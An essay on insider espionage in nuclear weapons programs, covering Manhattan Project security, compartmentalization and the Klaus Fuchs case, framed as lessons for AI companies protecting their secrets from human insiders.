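# Insider espionage in nuclear weapons programs, and what it teaches AI labs

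## What the bomb programs had to protect, and how their security worked

Nuclear espionage is passing secret information about nuclear weapons to another state without authorization. In the best-known cases the source was an insider, someone who uses authorized access to take, reveal or mishandle what the organization protects. The earliest cases arose inside the American, British and Canadian effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Later ones arose at the American weapons laboratories, in the European uranium industry and at an Israeli reactor site. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems now face a similar problem, because their staff hold files and know-how that other states would like to have.

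The wartime bomb program, the Manhattan Project, began in late 1942, when the US Army Corps of Engineers took over research that civilian scientists had led. The Army kept control until January 1947. Brigadier General Leslie Groves commanded the project. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, puts its wartime cost at $2 billion in 1945 dollars and its direct staff at over 125,000 at the peak. Turnover was so high that some 500,000 Americans worked on it at some point.

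Three sites mattered most. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, huge plants separated uranium-235, the scarce form of uranium that a bomb needs, from the common form. At Hanford, in Washington State, reactors turned uranium into plutonium, the other usable fuel. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, a laboratory under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs. Oak Ridge took 63 percent of the project's money and Hanford about 21 percent. Los Alamos took roughly 4 percent and had a little over 2,500 people at the end of the war, but it was where the whole design was put together.

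In 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, concluded that a bomb was feasible, and British advocacy won over American science administrators who had doubted that the work deserved the money. Churchill and Roosevelt later negotiated an alliance on the bomb. A British delegation went to Los Alamos, and a reactor research site opened in Quebec.

### Four kinds of secret

The bomb programs had at least four kinds of secrets to protect, and these secrets leak in different ways.

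The first secret was that the project existed, and that the United States thought a bomb likely enough to spend a fortune on. This was hard to hide, because one site alone used about 1 percent of the country's electricity. From 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most American scientists to withhold papers on uranium fission, but the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov guessed from the missing papers that a bomb program was under way. The secret lasted only until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

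Second, the programs had to protect their weapon designs. Los Alamos worked on two designs, a "gun" that shot one piece of uranium into another and an "implosion" design in which shaped explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. A physicist who understood implosion could pass the idea to an outsider from memory, without taking any documents off the site.

The third kind, production methods, covered how to make the fuel, which Wellerstein calls the key chokepoint in the development of nuclear weapons, then and now. The project pursued several ways of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work at scale, so knowing which had failed was also valuable. But a method abandoned at one time could work later. By 1944 the Americans had essentially abandoned the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes. German and Austrian scientists perfected it in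 the Soviet Union after the war, and centrifuge designs were later the main secrets at stake in the case of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan.

Finally, the programs had to protect their materials (ore, enriched uranium and plutonium). Fences and guards protect materials better than they protect ideas, because people can memorize ideas. But purchase orders can reveal what a plant is for, so the Army had plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

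According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an American government history, the officials in charge thought total secrecy was unlikely in so vast a project. They aimed to keep useful knowledge of its scientific concepts, industrial techniques and military objectives from getting out.

### Clearance, vetting and need-to-know

A clearance is an official decision that a person may be given classified information. It is based on vetting, which means checking that person's past, ties and conduct. Before the Army ran the bomb program, the civilian committee that took charge of uranium research in June 1940 already required clearances for all employees and strictly limited who could know what.

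Under the Army, vetting began with a routine check for everyone. Investigators then looked harder at people whose first check had turned up something worrying or too little information. These were typically scientists and technicians who had recently arrived from abroad, whom the project badly needed. Its leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what he could contribute because, as Groves later said, "Speed of accomplishment was paramount." On that reasoning, he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July 1943, knowing of his past Communist associations. A wartime clearance therefore sometimes meant that investigators had found something worrying and Groves had decided to accept the risk.

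Clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, and need-to-know limits which secrets a cleared person sees. Under the Army's regulations, a person must need the information to do his job, and he gets only as much of it as the job requires. Compartmentalization, which Groves called "the very heart of security," applies the same idea to a whole organization by dividing a project so that each group knows only its own part.

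The Army broke up plant blueprints so that no one could learn much from their share, and ordered equipment on terms that kept firms from making and assembling an item in the same place. At a plant in Oak Ridge, women turned dials on control panels to keep needles in range without knowing that they were steering streams of uranium ions. Officials gave the plant's workers a plausible but false account of the process.

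These rules limit what any one insider can take, but they are much less effective against people who need to understand the wider program to do their work. Los Alamos had many such people, and scientists there shared information more freely among themselves.

### Who did the guarding

In the United States, the Army's Military Intelligence Division, the Office of Naval Intelligence and the FBI shared counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping other states' spying. Under an agreement they revised in February 1942, the Army covered its own establishment, including civilians under military control, and a large part of the munitions industry. Its responsibilities therefore included the Manhattan Project. The FBI mostly watched Soviet agents and American Communists, and passed on what it learned when their contacts led to the project's laboratories.

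Groves wanted direct control of counterintelligence. A small group under John Lansdale, a lawyer turned Army officer, belonged to the Pentagon's intelligence staff but in practice reported to Groves. When the War Department decided to divide its domestic counterintelligence work among regional commands from January 1944, Groves had the group's functions moved into the project. The project's Counterintelligence Corps detachment eventually worked through eleven branch offices, from New York to Pasadena.

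Its agents worked in project offices and plants, set up listening posts and followed suspects under false identities. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an internal account of one agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, and of another who took a job as a bellhop and rose to bell captain within months.

The Army also had to watch its contractors, since private firms ran the big plants: Du Pont at Hanford, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman at Oak Ridge. Inspectors checked how the firms stored documents and whom they hired, and read their stock registration statements. When a contract ended, the Army made sure the firm returned its classified material or protected it properly.

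MI5, the British domestic security service, was responsible for vetting the scientists Britain sent, and the Americans relied on the result. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet source.

In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over from the Army. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the FBI investigated applicants and the Commission decided whether to clear them. The Act also created a legal category, "Restricted Data", for information on making and using atomic weapons and producing their fuel. The Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977, inherited the weapons laboratories and the job of clearing the people who work in them.

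### What the agents found

The best source for the scale of the problem is the project's own record. Groves commissioned it in late 1944, and it grew to thirty-six volumes, of which only a handful of copies existed. All of them are now public, some with deletions, on the page for the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. Volume 14 covers intelligence and security, and FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives its totals:

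| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Classified information reaching unauthorized people | over 1,500 |
| General "subversive" investigations | more than 1,000 |
| Suspected sabotage | about 200 |
| Suspected espionage | about 100 |

Most of the leak cases seem to have been careless talk, and the usual penalty for an employee was a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. In 1943 agents looked into several Protestant clergymen in the South whose sermons mentioned the energy in uranium-235. They traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and judged it harmless. The National Counterintelligence Center reports no definitely established act of sabotage by enemy agents, though someone, probably a disgruntled employee, drove nails through power cables at Oak Ridge.

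The National Counterintelligence Center writes of about one hundred "instances" of espionage, but the wartime history counts only suspected cases. Since 500,000 people passed through the project, that is about one suspected case for every 5,000 people. This ratio can't be used to determine how many were spies.

Some of the suspicions were correct. In 1943 and 1944 investigators found people passing information to Soviet contacts from the project's laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago. The laboratories generally dismissed the suspects without a trial, and the Army drafted some into posts where they could do no harm.

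Successes like these fed a belief that the system was working. An internal account from 1944, on a page the Department of Energy released only in 2014, credits prompt action with having "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information." Aftergood calls this mistaken. The most damaging wartime espionage took place at Los Alamos in late 1944 and early 1945, and the project's agents learned nothing of it during the war. A tally of cases includes only those that somebody noticed. Four Los Alamos figures matter most here: a trusted theorist, a machinist, a very young physicist and the director. The director was not a spy, but the agents had watched him by far the most closely.

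### Secrecy against whom?

Whether the system succeeded depends on whom it was supposed to keep out. In remarks reported in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein compares three threats as the project's leaders might have seen them: the Axis powers, the Soviet Union and Congress. He argues that Congress was a greater threat to the project than Soviet spies, because the spies had no interest in stopping it and Congress "could have shut the whole thing down."

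The project kept its work secret from the Axis. In early 1944 its leaders reported that they had found no Axis espionage against it, only "suspicious indications," and none came to light later in the war. But this tells us little about how strong the project's security was, because it seems never to have faced a competent Axis attempt at spying. The German army had reviewed the prospects for a bomb in early 1942 and decided against a major effort, and Wellerstein thinks neither Germany nor Japan was looking for an American bomb project. In 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed a story about Los Alamos that included a rumor about a giant explosive, and neither country seems to have noticed. Wellerstein, interviewed for WQXR's *Manhattan Project*, attributes this partly to poor Axis intelligence in America.

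Secrecy had mixed results against allies. The Americans used compartmentalization as a convenient reason to withhold information from the British, and the two countries took many months to negotiate what they would share. Secrecy failed outright against the Soviet Union, the ally that Groves most wanted to keep out. Stalin knew about the bomb before Vice President Harry Truman did.

Congress and the public did not know about the project for most of the war. It drew on general Army funds until its leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year. They briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944 and four senators in June, and all seven agreed to help get the money approved without saying what it was for. When Representative Albert Engel of Michigan balked in February 1945, the Secretary of War persuaded him not to object on the House floor by promising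 him a visit to some of the project's installations. Five congressmen, including Engel, toured Oak Ridge that May.

The press cooperated under a voluntary code. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to print anything about atomic energy or certain listed substances, including uranium and plutonium. Project staff eventually monitored about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, but some stories were still published. By the summer of 1945 the existence of a new atomic weapon was something of an open secret among Washington politicians and journalists, but no public debate followed.

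This third aim was therefore largely met, although it is odd to count that as a security success. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls secrecy a "blessing in disguise" because it let leaders make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. But this also meant that a system built to stop spies was better at shielding its managers from the people entitled to question them.

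The best-known cases from 1941 onward involve nine people. Two of them, Oppenheimer and the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, are included because of how the security system treated them. No court found that either man gave a secret to a foreign state.

| Person | Access | Recipient | Years active | Exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos | Soviet Union | 1941–1949 | 1950 | 14-year sentence in Britain; served nine |
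| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Soviet Union | 1944–1945 | 1950 | 15-year sentence; served ten |
| Julius and Ethel Rosenberg | None to the bomb project; Greenglass was Ethel's brother | Soviet Union | 1944–1945 for bomb secrets | 1950 | Execution in 1953; Ethel's role remains in dispute |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Soviet Union | From 1944 | 1995, in public | No charges |
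| J. Robert Oppenheimer | Director of Los Alamos, later a government adviser | None shown | None shown | 1954 hearing | Loss of clearance |
| Wen Ho Lee | Scientist at Los Alamos | None shown; investigators suspected China | Copied files 1993–1997 | 1999 | Guilty plea to one count of mishandling data, 2000 |
| A. Q. Khan | Employee of a Dutch subcontractor to the enrichment firm Urenco | Pakistan; later Iran, Libya and North Korea | 1970s; sales to other states later | 1979 for the theft, 2004 for the sales | Confession and pardon in Pakistan, 2004 |
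| Mordechai Vanunu | Technician at Israel's Dimona site | British press | 1985–1986 | 1986 | Abduction by Israel; 18-year sentence |

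## British vetting and Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German theoretical physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from 1941 to 1949. He spied first in Birmingham, then in New York and Los Alamos, and after the war at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment. He had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to England in 1933, after Hitler took power. British or American officials missed at least seven chances to stop him between 1934 and 1947.

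MI5's files on Fuchs have been open to the public since 2003, in the KV 2 series at the National Archives in London. They contain MI5 officers' notes to one another, so historians can follow much of what the officers knew and how they reasoned.

### A tip from the Gestapo

In 1934 the German consul in Bristol, where Fuchs was studying for his doctorate, told the local chief constable that Fuchs was a communist. The consul's information came from the police in Germany, who said Fuchs had joined the Communist Party, spoken for it in election campaigns and led a group that worked to break up the Nazi party. This was broadly right. Fuchs had spoken at Communist meetings and tried to disrupt Nazi ones, and Nazis had once beaten him up and thrown him into a river.

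*How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003), a BBC report on the released files, found no sign that anyone had examined the Gestapo's tip about Fuchs. The British discounted it because of its source, and the chief constable of Birmingham called it possibly biased. Their doubt made some sense, since the Nazi police had reason to smear a refugee, but the British could have checked the tip by asking people who knew Fuchs.

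Nevill Mott, who supervised Klaus Fuchs's doctorate, went with him to meetings of a society for cultural relations with the Soviet Union. Its members acted out Stalin's treason trials in translation, and Mott remembered Fuchs playing the prosecutor with "a cold venom." Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, from a history blog that is very critical of Fuchs's British patrons, quotes the story from Mott's memoir. Max Born, who employed Fuchs at Edinburgh from 1937, wrote that Fuchs "never concealed" his communism.

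In the London Review of Books in 1987, Max Perutz, a scientist who knew Fuchs during the war, quoted a physicist who said that he and Fuchs had belonged to the same Communist cell at Bristol. Fuchs's biographer Norman Moss replied that none of Fuchs's close friends knew he had been an active Communist in Germany. So an investigator who had asked around would probably have heard about Fuchs's strong Soviet sympathies, but might not have heard about his party membership.

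The British had a second chance to look into Fuchs's communism in 1940, when they interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada. They were rounding up Germans who might help a German invasion, so his hatred of the Nazis counted in his favor and they hardly considered his communism. Born had already given him a reference as an anti-Nazi who had belonged to the Social Democrats from 1930 to 1932. This was true, but it omitted that Fuchs then joined the Communist Party. In the camp, he joined a discussion group under Hans Kahle, a German Communist who had fought in Spain. The Royal Society put Fuchs on a list of scientists it wanted back urgently. Officials approved his release as an exceptional case in October 1940, and he was back in Edinburgh in January 1941.

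### Clearance for the British bomb project

Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, had helped start British bomb research in 1940 and wanted Fuchs as his assistant at Birmingham. The authorities at first told him not to tell Fuchs what the work was for. Peierls recalls replying that Fuchs would be no use to him without knowing exactly what they were trying to do, and that "there was no half-way house" (Spartacus Educational, *Klaus Fuchs*). Because the job required this knowledge, need-to-know rules offered little protection against Fuchs.

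MI5 asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs had come to notice for his political activities or associates. The chief constable replied that he had not, and that Peierls, who wanted to hire Fuchs, vouched for him. He added, on Fuchs's own word, that Fuchs took only a "passive" interest in politics, out of regard for British hospitality. The case for clearing Fuchs rested on the evidence in this reply.

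*'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), which draws on the MI5 files, finds that Fuchs was cleared despite concerns inside MI5. According to Coldspur, the Ministry of Aircraft Production was so desperate to beat Hitler that it admitted having no qualms about hiring a communist. Fuchs started work in May 1941, before the checks were complete, which later horrified some MI5 officers.

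Fuchs turned to spying almost at once. "When I learned the purpose of the work, I decided to inform Russia," he later confessed. He approached Jürgen Kuczynski, a German Communist in exile in London, who put him in touch with Soviet military intelligence. A Soviet document dates his recruitment to August 1941, but MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his offer to late that year. From 1942 he handed documents to Kuczynski's sister, Ursula Beurton, at meetings in Banbury.

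Fuchs spied because he believed the Soviets, who had been fighting Germany since June 1941, had a right to know about the bomb. Dick White, who later headed MI5, called his motives "relatively speaking pure." Nobody had bribed Fuchs or talked him into spying, so counterintelligence officers had no recruiter to watch for and no unexplained money to trace.

The Home Office made Fuchs a British subject in 1942, on an application he had filed in 1939. The Nuclear Museum dates his naturalization to August, and other accounts to July 31. The known record against him was still the disputed German tip, and he now had a year of useful war work in his favor. If the Soviet document is right, he had been a source for about a year when he swore allegiance to the King.

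### What MI5's officers argued about

MI5 looked at Fuchs again in 1943. In January, an officer named Daphne Bosanquet relayed an informant's report that Fuchs took part in "the usual propagandist activities" but was not prominent in them, and that people considered him a decent fellow. Later that year she reasoned that he could safely stay in his job because he had held it for some years without apparently causing trouble. She also thought it unlikely that he was "in close touch with anyone of interest." Fuchs passed his documents by hand, but according to Reynolds, that judgment rested on a two-week check of his mail.

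MI5 had been checking whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain. Another officer, A. d'Arcy Hughes, pointed out that a clever man with access to the most secret information was unlikely to cause trouble, but "might well be expected to be passing information to undesirable quarters." A spy has good reason to keep quiet about politics, so finding no political activity was very weak evidence that Fuchs wasn't one.

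Secrecy about the bomb probably made this worse. D'Arcy Hughes knew how highly the government classified the work, but none of the notes that Reynolds quotes mentions a bomb or discusses what the Soviet Union could do with one physicist's knowledge of it. The project was called Tube Alloys, a name meant to reveal nothing, and its managers had hesitated to tell even Fuchs what he would be working on. Officers who know only that a job is very secret will tend to apply the usual standard for such jobs, and Fuchs looked acceptable by that standard. They would have needed to know what he was helping to build to see that his case called for a much stricter one.

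### How the Americans came to rely on it

In late 1943 Fuchs joined the team of scientists that Britain was sending to the Manhattan Project. Major Garrett of MI5 wrote that Fuchs would be "rather safer in America," where he would not find it easy to contact communists. But Fuchs had a sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose husband had belonged to the Communist Party, and he spent that Christmas with them.

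In early 1944 Soviet intelligence assigned Fuchs a courier, Harry Gold, an American who had worked for the Soviets since 1934. Fuchs knew Gold only as "Raymond." They met in New York and, after Fuchs moved to Los Alamos that August, in Santa Fe. Fuchs could drive out of the laboratory's compound with secret papers in his car. When he had no copies to bring, he wrote out equations and data from memory.

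Garrett also advised in 1944 that it would not be "desirable to mention [Fuchs's] proclivities" to the American authorities. So the Americans never learned that MI5's officers had argued about him. General Groves accepted the British Supply Mission's assurance that British security had cleared every member of the team before it sailed.

No American agency ran its own check on Fuchs. The Army gave the FBI his name in March 1944, after the FBI asked who the British scientists were, and in August told the FBI of his transfer to Los Alamos. The Army never asked for an investigation, and the FBI could not start one itself because it had agreed in April 1943 not to investigate people connected with the bomb project unless military intelligence specifically requested it.

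Groves had been able to weigh Oppenheimer's Communist ties himself, but he couldn't do the same with Fuchs because London told him only that Fuchs was cleared. He badly wanted speed and might have taken Fuchs anyway. But he could also have kept Fuchs off the plutonium bomb, or had him followed when he left the site.

The arrangement continued after the war. In October 1947 a British official in Washington asked the new Atomic Energy Commission to clear Fuchs for a visit, and the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, agreed sixteen days later. The Commission had taken over the Army's clearances and could admit Fuchs on the basis of his. The FBI believed the law then required the Commission to request an investigation immediately. The Commission didn't request one, and the Bureau could not recall it ever doing so for a British or Canadian scientist. Wilson explained in February 1950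 that the Commission accepted those countries' clearances of their own people "just as they accept ours."

A records search might have turned up something on Fuchs by 1947. His name was on a list of Communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document. It was also in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a mathematician whom Canada investigated in its 1946 spy inquiry but never convicted. Both records predate the 1947 visit, though it is not clear when the FBI noticed Fuchs in them. Hansard (1950), the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that Prime Minister Clement Attlee answered "No, Sir" when Members of Parliament later pressed him on whether Canada had warned Britain about Fuchs in 1946.

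### The reviews at Harwell

Fuchs returned to Britain in the summer of 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell. By then MI5 was much more nervous about scientists, because Alan Nunn May, a British physicist with communist beliefs, had confessed in February to giving atomic research to the Soviets. He went to prison in May. Afterwards MI5 reviewed its records on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or thought to be on the far left.

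Michael Serpell, an MI5 officer, took up the argument that d'Arcy Hughes had lost. He wrote in 1946 that Fuchs's quiet political behavior did not reduce the danger. That November he added that a refugee scientist's possible danger to security should be a "prime issue," however valuable his work was. Roger Hollis, who later ran MI5, disagreed and saw nothing to persuade him that Fuchs was likely to be a spy.

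Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, also had doubts about Fuchs and passed them on to MI5 in late 1946. This time MI5 acted, and from January 1947 it kept Fuchs under surveillance for several months. Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet handlers, Kassimeris and Price explain, so the surveillance found nothing to distinguish him from an innocent man.

In the spring of 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers over their communist connections. Fuchs kept his post and was known for being strict about security. He sat on the Anglo-American committee that decided which atomic papers to release, and he always voted to keep them secret.

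### How well the defense holds up

Attlee gave the official defense in Parliament on March 6, 1950. He said the only evidence that Fuchs was a communist had come from the Gestapo, which in those days "accused everybody of being a Communist." He added that someone had looked into the claim and found no support for it, and that the authorities had kept a proper watch. Reynolds found nothing in the files to show that anyone had looked into it. Coldspur accuses MI5's leaders of lying to Attlee to protect the service.

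The claim that MI5 had only a Nazi source was untrue by January 1943 at the latest, when MI5's own informant described Fuchs's political activities. The claim was weak even before then, because MI5 could have asked Born or people in Bristol.

The need for his talent is a better argument. Britain was fighting for survival, the Soviet Union was an ally from June 1941, and MI5 had cleared a significant number of scientists with similar politics. Refusing all of them to stop a few would have considerably harmed the war effort. But this need justified taking a risk knowingly and then guarding against it, for example by warning Groves. In the notes now public, MI5's officers mostly persuaded themselves that the risk was small. The argument also became much weaker when the war ended. In 1946 MI5 had no comparable emergency to weigh against Serpell's objection, although Fuchs had already handed over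 the design of the plutonium bomb by then.

Checks of any kind would also probably have failed to catch Fuchs in the act. MI5 read his mail in 1943, watched him in 1947 and tapped his telephone in 1949, but found no evidence of espionage. A better inquiry could have established that he was a committed communist. Officials would then have had to decide whether to exclude him on that ground, which would also have excluded people who never betrayed anything.

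### Confession and trial

By the summer of 1949 American codebreakers had read wartime Soviet cables about a source in the British team, and the evidence soon narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls. The cables were too secret to use in court, so MI5 needed a confession. It assigned William Skardon, a former police detective, to get one.

Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in Leipzig, in communist East Germany, and Fuchs had told the authorities at Harwell that this might be a security problem. Skardon used this as a pretext to start a series of conversations with Fuchs about his personal life. In December 1949, Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew about the spying. Fuchs denied it, but a month later he confessed, first to his mistress in a hotel and about a week afterwards to Skardon.

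Fuchs said he had used his Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments, one for friendships and one for spying, and called the result "a controlled schizophrenia." This may help explain why colleagues who had shared offices and a house with him noticed nothing. He had come to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did. He seems to have expected to go back to work at Harwell, and he refused to tell Skardon the technical details of what he had given away, saying Skardon had no clearance to hear them. The government had to send Michael Perrin, a senior atomic official, to take that part of the confession.

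Fuchs's trial, on March 1, 1950, lasted an hour and a half. He pleaded guilty to four charges under the Official Secrets Act. His barrister argued that the first three offenses could not have harmed the state because Russia was Britain's ally at the time, according to a BBC account reprinted in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*. The judge, Lord Goddard, gave him the maximum sentence of fourteen years. The National Archives' catalog entry for his file, *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, states that the conviction "rested solely on his own detailed confession." Skardon had no way to stop Fuchs from continuing to deny the espionage, and if he had, the government would have had no case. Fuchs served nine years, then moved to East Germany and went back to physics.

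### Positive vetting, and the price of suspicion

In April 1950, according to Hansard, Attlee restated the existing rule that nobody "known to be a member of the Communist Party," or associated with it closely enough to raise legitimate doubts, could do work vital to the security of the state. Its weakness was the word "known," because vetting mainly meant searching existing files. A person passed if nobody had recorded any Communist ties, or if whoever read the file distrusted the source.

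Attlee's government therefore introduced positive vetting, in which investigators actively inquire into a person's life and views, for people in atomic work. Kassimeris and Price add that it did so largely because it had to convince the Americans that Britain was serious about security.

Positive vetting would have improved the odds of stopping Fuchs, but how much depends on what his referees would have told an investigator. Born left the Communist Party out of his wartime reference, although he later wrote that Fuchs had never hidden his views. Peierls lived in the same house as Fuchs for a time and, by Perutz's account, had no idea that he was a communist. An investigator would have needed to question several people directly and compare their answers.

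The new suspicion harmed innocent people. Peierls is the clearest false positive, an innocent person treated as a suspect. MI5 had opened his mail from January to May 1947 and found nothing. It investigated him again in 1949. When Fuchs was arrested, MI5 was tapping Peierls's telephone and heard him tell his wife the news. She asked whether he was in the same danger. MI5 kept Fuchs's closest colleagues under surveillance for several years, and tighter rules pushed some scientists out of classified work.

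Much of this suspicion fell on foreigners. Arnold thought it necessary to doubt foreign-born scientists, and in Washington Senator John Bricker took the arrest as proof that the United States should keep them off atomic projects. But Nunn May was British, and so was Donald Maclean, a diplomat who had sat on the same declassification committee as Fuchs and who defected to Moscow in 1951. *The Foreign Office ‘Thought Police’* (Lomas and Murphy) quotes a colleague of Maclean's, who explained that the prewar diplomatic service saw no need for security within its own ranks because it trusted the tradition of public service in the class from which it recruited. This was much the same mistake as accepting Peierls's word for Fuchs, and a rule about foreign birth would not have corrected it.

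### The damage to cooperation with the Americans

When police arrested Fuchs, Britain, Canada and the United States were negotiating over how to continue their wartime atomic partnership. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, recalled that the talks went into "a deep freeze from which they did not return in my time." Perutz blames Fuchs for destroying all prospect of joint work. *What's the Context?* (2020), by the Foreign Office's historians, concludes instead that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, and notes that American reluctance to share nuclear know-how had already strained the partnership. These views are compatible if Fuchs mainly prevented the closer partnership Britain was hoping for and left the more limited existing one in place.

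The FBI and MI5 also quarreled over access to Fuchs. The FBI wanted to find his American courier and sent an agent to London. The agent arrived the day after the arrest and went home in March without seeing Fuchs. MI5 explained that British law barred such an interview before the trial and during the time allowed for an appeal. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, was outraged, and the Bureau complained that the delay had seriously hampered its search. Its agents finally questioned Fuchs between May 20 and June 2, 1950, and he identified Gold from photographs.

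In a memorandum of March 10, 1950, the FBI proposed changes to the arrangement that had let Fuchs into American atomic work. A foreign government clearing a scientist for such work would send documentation of its findings, and the scientist would fill out a questionnaire for the FBI to see.

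## Compartmentalization at Los Alamos, and what the Soviet program gained

Once Fuchs had his clearance, the project could protect itself against him only by limiting what he could learn, which was the purpose of General Groves's compartments. Groves enforced them strictly between sites but let Oppenheimer relax them among the scientists at Los Alamos, where Fuchs worked from August 1944. Whether that exception was a mistake depends on how badly the scientists needed it and whether stricter rules would have stopped the actual spies.

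### The rules between sites

Under Army regulations, managers were to organize employees into small teams, each working on its own phase of a job and forbidden to inspect or discuss what the others did. Sites that needed to exchange data had written agreements listing what they could share and how. Project leaders needed permission from Groves or his district engineer to share anything outside an agreement.

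The National Counterintelligence Center describes one such agreement, from June 1943, between Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists under Arthur Compton developed the reactors that make plutonium. Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer decided that the two laboratories would exchange only data that helped the work at both. They barred information on production reactors, military weapons or development schedules, and listed by name the people who could take part. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

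According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *Why spy?* that many scientists were not even allowed to know where the other sites were. He names the physicist Katharine Way as one of the few whose work took her to all the major sites.

These rules hindered the bomb's designers. Los Alamos needed to know when its uranium and plutonium would arrive and how much to expect, but Groves forbade discussion of production schedules there. In June 1943 his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the Chicago rules might be too strict. Within weeks Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were also worried that Los Alamos had too few channels to the other laboratories.

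### Oppenheimer's exception

Groves first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists in uniform. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, and Groves backed down. Oppenheimer insisted that people inside the laboratory be able to talk freely to one another. In return, he accepted tight controls on their contact with the outside.

He set out the internal policy in a memo titled "Dissemination of Information," dated June 21, 1943. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein describes it as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange most of the scientists preferred and Groves's "stifling compartmentalization."

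The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains how the policy worked. People could read secret papers if doing so would help them work more effectively or maintain security more easily. A group leader could give someone access to specific information, and a division leader could recommend any properly cleared person for general access. The library kept a list of who could see which documents. No rule restricted conversation, although the laboratory urged everyone to think before speaking.

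Sharing secrets with people can help them keep those secrets, because someone who doesn't know which facts are sensitive may give one away by accident. At the production plants, the Army took the opposite approach and asked workers to accept the need for secrecy largely on faith.

Oppenheimer also started a technical colloquium, which soon met every week. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians and other non-staff. Badges marked the difference in rank. The white button in Oppenheimer's badge photograph indicated the highest level of clearance, according to *Guarding Science*, a history by an archivist at the laboratory (Piccolo, 2022).

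The outer controls were much stricter. A fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, and a second enclosed the whole community. From December 1943 the Army censored all personal mail, and the security office listened to some long-distance calls. Until the fall of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Inside the fence, though, scientists often forgot to lock up their papers, and night patrols collected about thirty loose documents a week. Oppenheimer worried about this mainly because it might give the military a reason to take over the laboratory's security.

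### Speed against exposure

Some scientists thought that even this compromise conceded too much to Groves. The physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos on April 26, 1943, after about a month, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an account of the laboratory's early days. He wrote that the security policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back."

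Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told a committee of Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said that people on the project had failed to realize they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, because those who knew one half of the argument never met those who knew the other. The eighteen-month figure is Szilard's own guess, and he had quarreled with Groves throughout the war. But the kind of failure he described is plausible, because people can't ask for information if they don't suspect it exists.

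Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told a story about the same problem in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, visited the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge and saw people wheeling around a tank of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the enriched uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

The plant's senior people knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would take, and thought they were safe if they kept less than that in one place. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, or that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. In water, a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill people nearby, even though the uranium would not explode like a bomb.

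Los Alamos worked out safe quantities of uranium, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain them. If the Army objected, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood how the process worked. An officer agreed after a few minutes' thought. Feynman explained the physics, and the engineers redesigned the plant. The danger from uranium in solution is real, but Feynman was a practiced storyteller recalling events from thirty years earlier, so he may have embellished the details.

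The Oak Ridge staff should have learned about slow neutrons under Groves's own need-to-know rule. The rule failed because the staff couldn't ask about a danger they had never heard of, and the physicists who understood it worked elsewhere and didn't know how the plant stored its uranium.

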